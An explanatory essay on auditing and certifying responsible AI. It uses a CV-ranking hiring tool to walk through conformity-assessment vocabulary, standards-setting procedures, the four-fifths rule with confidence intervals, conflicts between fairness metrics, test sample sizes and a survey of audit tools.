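# Assessing and certifying responsible AI: tools, standards, gaps in auditing and who should set the metrics

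## What does it mean to verify that an AI system is responsible?

Responsible AI is the usual name for a set of principles that governments, companies and professional associations have adopted for artificial intelligence, including fairness, transparency, accountability and safety. These principles give a general direction but don't specify how to check whether a particular system follows them. Standards, audits and certificates are used for that, and there are many standards. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, analysed 517 entries in a public catalogue of AI standards, some of them successive versions of one document.

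Verifying that an AI system is responsible means producing evidence that would satisfy someone who did not build it, and it matters a good deal who that person is. For example, a software company might sell a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs. An employer runs a few hundred CVs through it for each vacancy, and recruiters read the top thirty or so. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, treats employment as a high-risk area with strict obligations.

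The employer wants to know that the people at the top of the list can do the job, and that this holds for its own vacancies as well as for the vendor's demonstration data. It also wants rankings it could defend against a discrimination claim, and some assurance that software updates won't change them without notice. An applicant wants to know whether the tool read her CV correctly, whether two years of childcare or a degree from abroad lowered her ranking, whether anyone will tell her that software ranked her, and whether she can get a person to review the result. A regulator wants to know whether the tool puts women, older people or ethnic minorities at a disadvantage across many employers, whether vendor and employer kept records that would reveal it, and who is accountable for the result. These concerns overlap less than one might expect. Equal shortlisting rates for men and women, for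 example, would partly satisfy the regulator but wouldn't show the applicant whether the tool had read her CV correctly.

### From principle to certificate

Getting from a principle to a certificate takes several steps, each with a different question to answer. The table shows these steps for fairness, using one concern about the CV tool.

| Link | Question it answers | For the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
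| Principle | What matters? | Applicants deserve fair treatment |
| Requirement | What exactly has to be true, and of what? | The tool shortlists similarly qualified men and women at similar rates |
| Metric | How does one measure it? | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's |
| Threshold | How much is enough? | A ratio no lower than a stated figure |
| Evidence | What did anyone observe? | A year of ranking logs, with applicants' sex |
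| Audit finding | Does the evidence meet the requirement? | An auditor's conclusion that it does or does not |
| Certificate | Who vouches for the finding, and for what? | A signed statement that covers a named version and use |

The requirement in the second row concerns men and women with similar qualifications, but the metric in the third row compares all the men with all the women, because shortlisting rates are easier to measure than similarity of qualifications. A tool could therefore meet the threshold but violate the requirement, or satisfy the requirement but miss the threshold.

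Agarwal and Nene divide the work of verification into five layers and name who is responsible for each. Governments and multilateral organisations write the law. Standards organisations write both the standards and the procedures for assessing systems against them. Academics and industry build the tools and metrics, and developers and auditors run certification. None of the layers is dedicated to setting thresholds, and the same gap appears in practice. Schiff observes that the international technical reports on bias and robustness introduce expectations about performance but often don't give precise numbers. If neither the law nor the standard sets a threshold, the vendor, the customer or the auditor has to choose one, and two auditors with the same logs can reach opposite findings without either making a mistake.

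### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

People outside the field use "test", "audit" and "certification" almost interchangeably, but specialists give them fixed meanings. ISO/IEC 17000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines these terms (ISO/IEC, 2020). It groups them under conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. A specified requirement is a stated need or expectation, and it may be detailed or general, so "The tool shall treat applicants fairly" would qualify. When a requirement is that vague, the assessor has to judge what fulfils it.

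The same check carries different weight depending on who performs it. In a first-party assessment, the vendor checks its own tool or hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, so an audit described as "external" may still be first-party. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the tool, such as an employer considering buying it. ISO/IEC also put consumer groups and regulators in this category because they represent users' interests. A third party is independent of the vendor and has no user interest in the tool.

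Testing determines a characteristic of a thing by a set procedure, such as running ten thousand CVs through a hiring tool and counting who reaches the shortlist. The result may be only a number. In an inspection, the inspector also judges whether the thing conforms to requirements, relying on professional expertise where those requirements are general. An audit gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the thing fulfils the requirements, which somebody must define before the audit begins. If an employer asks a consultant to "audit the tool for bias" without saying what would count as bias, the work may be a useful investigation, but it isn't an audit because the consultant has no criteria against which to make a finding.

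In this vocabulary, "verification" means confirming that a claim about past events or existing results is true, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning. Confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible is called "validation". If a vendor says its tool shortlisted men and women at similar rates last year, an assessor can verify that from the logs. If the vendor says the tool will do the same for a hospital that has never used it, the assessor can only validate the claim. Buyers mostly want claims about future use confirmed, but most of the available evidence concerns past results.

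After the checks, someone reviews the results, decides whether they show that the requirements are met and, if so, issues a statement. The statement is called a declaration if the vendor issues it and a certification if a third party does; there is no specific term for one issued by a second party. Each statement applies only to a specified scope, and keeping it valid requires repeated checks, called surveillance, after which the issuer may suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC add that such a statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee, so an employer with a certified CV tool can still lose a discrimination case.

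ISO does not issue certificates, so an "ISO-certified" organisation has been certified by a separate certification body. An accreditation body may attest that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. For example, by November 2025 the British and Dutch accreditation bodies had accredited BSI, the British Standards Institution, to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). This accreditation covers BSI's competence as a certifier, not the quality of anybody's AI. Accreditation bodies can use a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, as their criteria for this kind of work (IEC, 2025). Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

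### Organisation, process or system

It is easy to mistake what an AI certificate covers. It may cover an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which it directs its AI work. It may cover a development process, meaning the steps one team took to build one tool, including where the training data came from and who tested what before release. Or it may cover a particular AI system, such as the CV tool as a given employer has installed it.

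The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates concern the management system, whereas the AI Act is aimed at individual AI systems. It adds that the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger company. A newly formed company may also be able to obtain certification before it is fully operational if it can show suitable procedures, policies and governance structures, so a vendor could in principle hold the certificate before its tool had ranked any CVs.

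One object of assessment can pass while another fails. Suppose the vendor's procedures require each team to look for bias, record what it finds and get a manager's signature. The team finds that the tool marks down career gaps, the manager accepts the risk, and the file is complete. An auditor who checks whether the management system works as written may find nothing wrong, even though the tool still marks down parents who took time off. Or suppose the vendor follows every step of its development process, including a bias test on past applicants for office jobs, which the tool passes. An employer then buys the tool to fill warehouse jobs in another country, where it ranks people the test never covered.

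Good test results also don't show that a system was developed under sound procedures. Two programmers who keep no records and follow no procedures might write a tool that does well on ten thousand test CVs. That result applies only to the version they tested, so they need new evidence once they retrain the model. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully addresses whether performance stays consistent through retraining.

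*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on the difference between "responsible AI", meaning sound internal practice, and "trustworthy AI", meaning real-world outcomes that outsiders can verify. It makes a comparison with car buyers, who rely on the standards and tests a car had to pass and on its incident record on the road, rather than on the dealer's word that the factory followed good safety practice. The paper also separates the model from the system around it. A benchmark score describes a model under controlled conditions, but a hiring tool's effect on applicants also depends on where the employer sets the cutoff for shortlisting and whether recruiters ever look below it. The paper argues for outcome-based certification, so it has reason to stress the weakness of process checks, but the distinction between practice and outcomes holds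 whether or not one accepts that remedy.

Process checks still have advantages. Schiff contrasts standards that prescribe procedures with standards that set performance targets. An auditor can more easily confirm that a team followed a procedure, but this risks rewarding box-ticking. Performance targets leave developers free to find their own solutions, but they can be hard to audit and open to gaming. He favours numerical measures where they fit and structured procedures elsewhere. For the CV tool, numerical measures suit shortlisting rates, while a structured procedure is probably better for checking whether a rejected applicant can get a meaningful second look.

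### Who writes the standards, and how

ISO and IEC are federations of national members, and in their joint committees, including the one for AI, each country has one vote. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association that writes its own standards. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their members are national standards bodies, from 34 countries according to SIST (2020), and must adopt each European standard unchanged as a national standard. National standards bodies include BSI in Britain, DIN in Germany and ANSI in the United States. BSI also audits AI management systems, and it advertises those audits in the same brochure that presents it as the UK's national standards body (BSI, 2025).

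The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) often appears in the same list, including Agarwal and Nene's, but it is a different kind of institution. It is a government institute for measurement science that publishes technical guidance under its own authority, without a vote of national members. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from a public agency, and Schiff classifies it that way.

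Standards bodies follow different procedures but share the same broad stages, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication and later review. ISO/IEC 42007, a draft guide to designing certification and other assessment schemes for AI systems, is partway through these stages. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 42007* shows that the ballot on whether to start work opened on 2 July 2024 and that the project entered the committee's programme that November. Under current rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a new project needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts to do the work.

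Those experts write the first drafts, and ISO says they serve as independent specialists rather than as delegates of their countries. A committee draft then goes to the national members, who have eight to sixteen weeks to comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. This stage began on 20 November 2025 for ISO/IEC 42007, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD 42007*.

A standards committee revises its draft until the chair judges that there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide what counts as an important part. They must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but the objector has no veto. Agreement among the participants is not evidence that a metric in the text measures fairness well.

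The next version, the enquiry draft, goes to all national bodies for a twelve-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Because the second condition covers all votes, it gives countries outside the committee some influence. If thirty participating countries vote, twenty for and ten against, the draft meets the first condition but fails the second, because a third of all votes are negative. Ten more votes in favour, from countries that took no part in the committee's work, would reduce the negative share to exactly a quarter, and the draft would pass.

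National standards bodies consult in their own countries before they vote on a draft. Germany's public comment period on ISO/IEC 42007 ran until 3 November 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), and ISO lists the draft as still in the enquiry phase. If the committee makes technical changes after the enquiry, it must hold another vote, normally a six-week ballot on a final draft whose substance can no longer change. Otherwise, the draft can go straight to publication.

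Under the rules, ISO/IEC also cancel a project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The committee must review a new standard within five years of publication. The vendor of a CV tool may retrain its model many times in that period.

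## How does a principle become a metric, and what is lost on the way?

Fair treatment can't be counted directly, so someone has to decide what fairness consists of in a given setting, which observable facts would reveal it, and how to collect and combine those facts. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe this process with a framework from the social sciences, which have spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. It starts from a background concept, which is everything people associate with a word like "fairness". Narrowing this gives a systematised concept, an explicit definition tied to observable things. Measurement instruments are the procedures that put the definition into practice, and applying them to data produces the measurements.

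For the CV-ranking tool, the background concept might include judging people on ability, treating like cases alike and giving applicants a chance to object. A vendor might define fairness as shortlisting men and women at similar rates, then write a script that takes applicants' sex from an online form and the shortlist from the tool's logs. The definition leaves out the chance to object, and the script excludes applicants who didn't state their sex on the form. Wallach and colleagues want developers to settle the definition separately from the script, because people without technical training can dispute a definition more easily than code.

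Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the quality it is named after. Shortlisting rates are a reasonable measure of access to interviews but a weaker measure of fair treatment. Reliability is the degree to which a metric gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. If two reviewers grade the clarity of the same rejection letters and disagree about half of them, the grades are unreliable. The vendor's script is reliable because it makes the same omissions every time, but that consistency does not make it more valid.

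Construct validity comes from psychological testing, and US hiring guidelines apply it to selection procedures. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), a construct validity study should show that a procedure measures characteristics that matter for success in the job. For the CV tool, this raises the questions of whether its ranking measures suitability for the job and whether the fairness metric measures fairness. A tool that picked applicants at random would do well on equal shortlisting rates but would not help the employer find suitable applicants.

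There is some direct evidence that a fairness metric can fail to detect unfairness in hiring. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to equalise base rates, the share of each group with the favourable outcome. The usual metrics then suggested parity, and repeating the calculation would have given the same result. But data from an audit study, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in something like the name, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

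### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose an employer uses the CV tool as a first screen, and the tool lets through 100 of 200 men and 76 of 200 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.38, so the impact ratio for women is 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. New York City's audit law for hiring tools uses this metric.

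Someone has to set a threshold before a ratio of 0.76 can count as good or bad. The best-known threshold is the US four-fifths rule. Under the EEOC text, federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool's ratio is below 0.80, so the tool fails on a simple reading of the rule.

But 400 applicants are only a sample of the people the tool might screen, and another 400 would give a somewhat different ratio. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error depends on the four counts:

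standard error = √(1/76 − 1/200 + 1/100 − 1/200) = √0.01316 ≈ 0.1147

The logarithm of 0.76 is about −0.274. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −0.499 to −0.050, which converts back to a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.95. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and an auditor can say with some confidence that the tool selects men more often than women. But 0.80 lies well inside the interval, so the auditor cannot say whether the tool's true ratio meets the rule of thumb's threshold.

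If the selection rates stayed the same, it would take about 3,850 applicants of each sex to bring the top of the interval below 0.80. A single vacancy attracts far too few applicants for that. If 150 men and 150 women apply and the top thirty consist of 17 men and 13 women, the ratio is again 0.76, but the interval runs from 0.39 to 1.52. Giving two of the men's places to women would bring the ratio to 1.

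So a threshold needs a rule for uncertainty as well as a number. One auditor might compare the observed ratio with 0.80 and fail the tool. Another might fail a tool only if the whole interval lies below 0.80, so this one would pass. The second policy is lenient and rewards a vendor for keeping few records, since less data means a wider interval. An auditor who instead requires the whole interval to lie above 0.80 puts the burden of proof on the vendor, but will also fail some small employers' tools that are fine. Statistics can't determine which policy is right, and who should choose is a separate question.

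Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, trace the 0.80 threshold to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies called it a rule of thumb and wanted a practical way to direct their enforcement work towards serious discrepancies. The Guidelines themselves say that smaller differences can count as adverse impact and that larger ones may not, for instance when the numbers are small. Courts have generally refused to treat the ratio as decisive. US disparate-impact cases concern neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, and in these cases a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding against the employer. Software developers nonetheless often cite the rule as a test of legal compliance.

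Raghavan and Kim also show that the ratio depends on how selective the employer is. A firm that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. A firm that hires 90% and 73% has a ratio of about 0.81 and passes, although the gap is 17 percentage points instead of half a point.

Their objection to cut-off scores applies more directly to the CV tool. The ratio can only be calculated from yes-or-no outcomes, but the tool produces a ranking. A vendor could choose a cut-off at which men and women pass at equal rates even though men occupy most of the top places. If recruiters start at the top and stop when they have enough candidates, the women who passed may never get a call. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who run parity tests on a model, remove the data that contribute to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. This may be a good-faith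 attempt to reduce discrimination, but it can also be a way to avoid lawsuits without finding out why the gap arose.

In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the US Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, partly because they press employers to make decisions by race to avoid statistical disparities. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not end private claims or claims under state law. The Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared in June. According to National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda at that time projected a final rescission of its interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Raghavan and Kim, who want better tests for discrimination, and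 the Justice Department, which wants narrower liability, both think employers shape their hiring to fit the threshold.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

The impact ratio takes no account of whether the tool picks the right people. Other fairness metrics do, and they compare the tool's mistakes across groups. They need four quantities, which for the CV tool are as follows:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group's applicants who could do the job.
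- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of selected applicants who could do the job.
- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of applicants who could not do the job but whom the tool selects anyway.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of applicants who could do the job but whom the tool rejects.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed why PPV, FPR and FNR usually cannot all be the same across groups, though that seems a reasonable requirement. Her case was COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, because ProPublica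 had compared error rates and Northpointe had compared PPV.

The conflict follows from simple counting. In a group of N applicants, pN could do the job, and the tool selects a fraction (1 − FNR) of them. The other (1 − p)N could not do the job, and the tool selects a fraction FPR of those. By the definition of PPV, the number of wrongly selected applicants divided by the number of rightly selected ones equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Hence

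FPR × (1 − p) / [(1 − FNR) × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, every term on the right side of the equation is equal except p/(1 − p), so when the base rates differ, the false-positive rates have to differ too. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. The first group's FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the second group's is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05.

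The table shows the results of applying these figures to 1,000 applicants from each group, and then of changing how the tool treats group B to satisfy other definitions of fairness. In every row, the tool finds 80% of the capable applicants.

| Group and policy | Could do the job | Selected | PPV | FPR | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Group B, same PPV as A | 200 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
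| Group B, same FPR as A | 200 | 320 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Group B, same selection rate as A | 200 | 500 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

When PPV is equal, shortlisted applicants from either group are equally likely to be able to do the job, but the tool fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. Raising group B's selection rate to match group A's brings the impact ratio to 1, but then about two-thirds of the people the tool selects from group B can't do the job. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites the more general result that when base rates differ, any classifier with equal selection rates makes large errors on at least one group.

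Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2017 for tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Such a tool is calibrated if a given score means the same probability in every group, and balanced if people with the same true outcome receive the same average score whatever their group. When base rates differ between groups, no tool can be both unless it predicts perfectly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) recounts this result and argues that "no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify fairness".

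These results hold only if the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes. In Chouldechova's identity, the conflict disappears if the tool never selects anyone who can't do the job. The results also require the metrics to match exactly across groups, which critics have challenged. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real-world datasets in which researchers accepted small disparities and found many models that were approximately fair on the conflicting metrics. This helps a vendor whose groups have similar base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* also allows for approximate fairness, but finds that it reduces predictive power more as base rates move apart.

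The calculation also assumes that someone knows who could do the job. That assumption matters a lot in hiring because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. For the people it hired, it may have only managers' ratings, and if managers underrated women, the measured base rate for women is too low. Part of the conflict would then come from bad records and not from any difference between the applicants. A vendor that cites the theorem to excuse a gap should first have to defend its base rates.

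When fairness metrics truly conflict, choosing one means deciding which mistakes matter most, and to whom. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone. In hiring, false negatives do the most harm to a capable applicant, while an employer paying for interviews will care about positive predictive value (PPV). A regulator worried about access to work may put selection rates first, and none of these three choices is a technical error.

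The same person may also apply more than one idea of fairness. In *I think this is fair* (2025), researchers asked people to assess the fairness of an AI system for credit decisions and to choose the metrics and thresholds themselves. Of the 26 participants who focused on outcomes, 20 often chose different metrics for different applicant features, while six kept to one metric, as experts often do. A standard that prescribes a single fairness metric would make vendors easier to compare, but it would conflict with most of these participants' choices.

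### How many tests are enough?

For some requirements the metric is uncontroversial and the difficulty is the amount of evidence. Suppose the vendor wants to show that the tool rarely loses a qualification when it reads a CV. It runs n test CVs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

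(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Ten thousand tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. To show that it is probably below 1 in 10,000, the vendor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one test fails. Across a million applications, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would affect about a hundred people.

The calculation also favours the vendor. It assumes that the test CVs are independent draws from the same population as the real applicants, so 30,000 rewordings of a hundred CVs would not be enough. It assumes that checkers notice every failure. If they miss one in five, the vendor needs 37,500 tests for the same bound, and even 30,000 tests take 2,500 hours to check at five minutes a CV. The bound applies only to the average failure rate across all applicants. If 1% of applicants have degrees from abroad,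 a sample of 30,000 contains about 300 people with such degrees, and finding no failures among them is compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 100 for that group.

### Principles that resist a single number

Transparency, accountability and explainability pose a different problem because each concerns a relationship between people as well as a property of software. An auditor can count the documents a vendor publishes, but a 400-page technical file may satisfy the auditor while an applicant learns nothing from it. Transparency therefore depends on who needs the information and for what purpose. If a vendor scores well on transparency to regulators and poorly on transparency to applicants, an average of the two scores would not accurately describe either.

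Accountability depends on who has to answer for a decision, who can question them, and whether anything happens as a result. An auditor can check for a named manager, a log of decisions and a working appeals procedure. Adding up scores for ten such items can mislead, because a company with nine out of ten may lack the one that makes the others useful, such as the power to reverse a rejection. Wallach and colleagues use the term structural validity for whether a metric combines its parts in a way that matches how they relate to the concept. Outcome counts are also ambiguous. If reviewers overturn only 1% of rejections on appeal, the tool may be very good, or the reviewers may be approving whatever it produces.

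An explanation has to be accurate about the model and useful to the person who receives it, and improving one can harm the other. "Your two-year career gap lowered your ranking" is easy to understand, but it may only roughly describe a calculation with thousands of inputs. A complete list of those inputs would be accurate but would not help the applicant. Researchers can measure each property to some extent, for example by removing the gap from the CV to see whether the ranking changes as the explanation implies, or by asking applicants what they would do differently. The two results should be reported separately, with a note of who took part. Combining them into a single explainability score would require weighting accuracy against usefulness, and there is no obvious way to set the weights.

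### Generative systems and the reliability of metrics

Selection rates have clear inputs, but newer hiring tools can write free-form text about candidates, and Raghavan and Kim consider parity tests ill-suited to such tools. The problem is acute for generative AI because the qualities being measured are abstract and people disagree about what they mean. Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluating generative AI is therefore a problem of social-science measurement.

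The main example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first has to choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then a definition of "demeaning". Research in linguistics and psychology suggests observable patterns, including comparisons of a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The score can be the total number of times these patterns appear in the system's output. Even with the definition complete, the evaluator has to choose who counts the patterns, and each choice can change the result. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training.

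Wallach and colleagues then list several ways to question the result, each giving a different kind of evidence about its validity. Members of the groups might object that the list leaves out a pattern, such as calling disabled people "inspirational". The counts should resemble those from another method that looks for the same patterns. They should also differ from a measure of hostility, since otherwise the metric may be picking up rudeness in general. The evaluator should also consider the consequences of using the metric, because a company that uses it to suppress demeaning text might also block replies to disabled users who want advice about their own experiences.

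By this standard, many benchmarks skip a step. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, define a stereotype only broadly, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts. In mathematics, some scores correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a system's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. The diagnosis in *Position* is more convincing than its remedy, which it illustrates with examples without testing whether evaluators who follow it get better measurements. The full process would also be expensive for a small vendor.

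Even a well-chosen concept can end up in a faulty formula. In *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) draw on their studies of recommender systems, the software that suggests items such as jobs, products or scientific papers. Researchers have used more than 30 fairness metrics for these systems. Some fail to produce a score because the calculation divides by zero. Others have a nominal range wider than the scores real inputs can produce. If a metric supposedly runs from 0 (fairest) to 1 but can only reach values between 0.3 and 0.6, a score of 0.5 looks middling but is close to the worst possible. Some metrics stay near 0 however unfair the system is. The team also found that measuring fairness between groups can't replace measuring fairness between individuals, so an evaluator needs to do both.

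Rampisela and colleagues turn these findings into five questions for anyone designing a metric: which inputs make the calculation invalid, what range the metric has and how to interpret it, which inputs produce the highest and lowest scores, how sensitive the metric is to changes in the input, and whether it merely repeats an existing metric.

The impact ratio does fairly well on these five questions. It is undefined only when the tool selects nobody, and it runs from 0, when one group gets no places, to 1, when selection rates are equal. Its sensitivity is a weakness in small samples, as the top-thirty example showed. It doesn't duplicate the difference between selection rates, since the two can rank the same pair of employers in opposite orders. Rampisela and colleagues call their questions a bare minimum, and a metric could pass all five while measuring the wrong thing. The questions also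 concern faults in the formulas, and the published tools that use those formulas may have separate faults.

### What imperfect metrics can still do

One reply is that imperfect metrics still expose large failures. Wallach and colleagues have heard a version of this argument, that current evaluations are flawed but "kind of work". They answer that this is no longer enough when companies use generative systems in so many real settings, and that without an agreed process it is hard to tell when two measurements are comparable.

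The reply is stronger than that answer allows. If the CV tool had let through 30 of the 200 women instead of 76, the impact ratio would be 0.30, with a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.43. The sample of 400 applicants, which was too small to settle the earlier case, would be large enough here, and the finding would be the same at any threshold from 0.70 to 0.80. Likewise, if the tool garbles one CV in a hundred, 300 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure, whereas supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes a hundred times as many tests. Despite their criticism, Raghavan and Kim think parity tests can help diagnose discriminatory effects after the fact.

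A crude metric won't catch every failure. If it stays near its fairest value whatever happens, it will miss large problems as easily as small ones. The resampled hiring data looked fair on the usual metrics despite a 10% disparity. A very bad score is still a strong reason to investigate a tool, even if the metric is crude. The good score that a certificate relies on is weaker evidence, because it could also come from a small sample, a convenient cut-off or a definition that left out the applicant's complaint.

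## Which assessment tools exist, and do they work?

Many auditors use ready-made software to calculate metrics. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 152 audit practitioners in which 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, a free IBM library for measuring and reducing bias. Only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. In this field, "tool" can also mean a questionnaire, template, training course or guideline, and these produce very different kinds of evidence.

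### What each kind of tool can show

A checklist or questionnaire is a set of questions for the people who build or buy a system. Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist is a prominent example, which its designers wrote with practitioners. If the vendor of the CV tool fills it in, the answers record what the vendor's staff say they did, such as looking for bias against parents. An auditor can compare those answers with other records, but they don't show how the tool ranked any applicant.

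Documentation templates standardise what a developer discloses, but the information still comes from the developer. A model card summarises a model's intended use, performance and risks, and a datasheet describes a dataset's origin and purpose. An employer could learn from a good model card that the vendor had tested the CV tool only on applicants for office jobs, which matters if the vacancies are in a warehouse.

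Test libraries measure the system itself. Many are listed in the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a public collection run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. One entry, added in November 2026, is a bias-auditing program for beginners. The user uploads a table of outcomes and chooses a sensitive attribute, and the program calculates each group's approval rate and the gap between them. For the 200 men and 200 women in the earlier example, it would give rates of 50% and 38% and a gap of 12 percentage points. That is direct evidence of what the CV tool did to those 400 people, but it doesn't show whether the men and women were similarly qualified.

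In an impact assessment, an organisation forecasts whom a system could harm and how badly, and states what it will do about it. For the CV tool, the employer might identify people with foreign degrees as a group at risk and promise them a human review. The assessment is most useful before anyone builds the system, when the employer can still decide not to rank applicants by software. Once the system is in use, somebody has to check the forecast against what happens.

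Monitoring tools collect evidence after release. The OECD's recent entries include a Korean software kit that logs a system's decisions and any human reviews of them. According to its listing, the kit does not certify compliance. Such logs could show that women's shortlisting rate fell after the vendor retrained the CV tool in March, which a test from the previous year could not. But the logs can't show this if nobody recorded applicants' sex.

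### A survey of 390 audit tools

Ojewale and colleagues made the first broad attempt to find out which of these tools exist for auditors and what they are good for. In August 2022, they collected 148 tools from academic audits, news articles, government reports, law firms' publications and existing lists. They sorted these into categories, then searched Google and the code-sharing site GitHub for more tools in the categories that had few, until they found no new kinds. This added 181 tools by October 2022, and updates through September 2023 added 61 more. They grouped the 390 tools into seven stages of an audit.

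| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Number | Possible use for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms to investigate | 43 | Gather complaints from applicants |
| Standards identification and management | Choose principles, criteria and methods | 184 | Draw up a checklist for fair hiring |
| Transparency infrastructure | Examine a system through access its operator provides | 12 | Submit test CVs through the vendor's interface |
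| Data collection | Gather evidence about how a system behaves in use | 42 | Ask applicants to share their results |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a system's behaviour | 116 | Compare men's and women's shortlisting rates |
| Audit communication | Present findings to a wider audience | 2 | Chart the results for jobseekers |
| Advocacy | Press for a response to the findings | 13 | Bring rejected applicants together |

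The numbers add up to more than 390 because one tool can support several stages. They also vary slightly within the study, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the study's total as 435, presumably from another version. These differences are too small to affect the overall imbalance, with 300 entries for setting standards and analysing performance, and 58 for discovering harms, communicating results and advocacy combined. Careless searching is unlikely to explain the imbalance, since the team went looking for tools in the sparse categories.

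Even the stages with many tools are less useful than they look. The standards identification stage includes 75 statements of principles and similar documents, which are too general to audit against. Only six tools at this stage help auditors set standards with the people a system affects. Performance analysis has 63 tools for accuracy and safety, 33 for explainability and 27 for fairness, but only two for qualitative analysis, such as studying how rejected applicants understood the decision.

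The team also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, newsrooms and charities. These auditors often adapted general software or built their own. A journalist described writing custom programs to collect data from websites and then struggling to keep them running. A government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant, and the survey found no tool designed to help with that. Several people wanted more standardised methods but found existing frameworks too vague and too focused on fairness. One interviewee from civil society worried that policies were adopting the language of audits without settling the question "What are we auditing for?"

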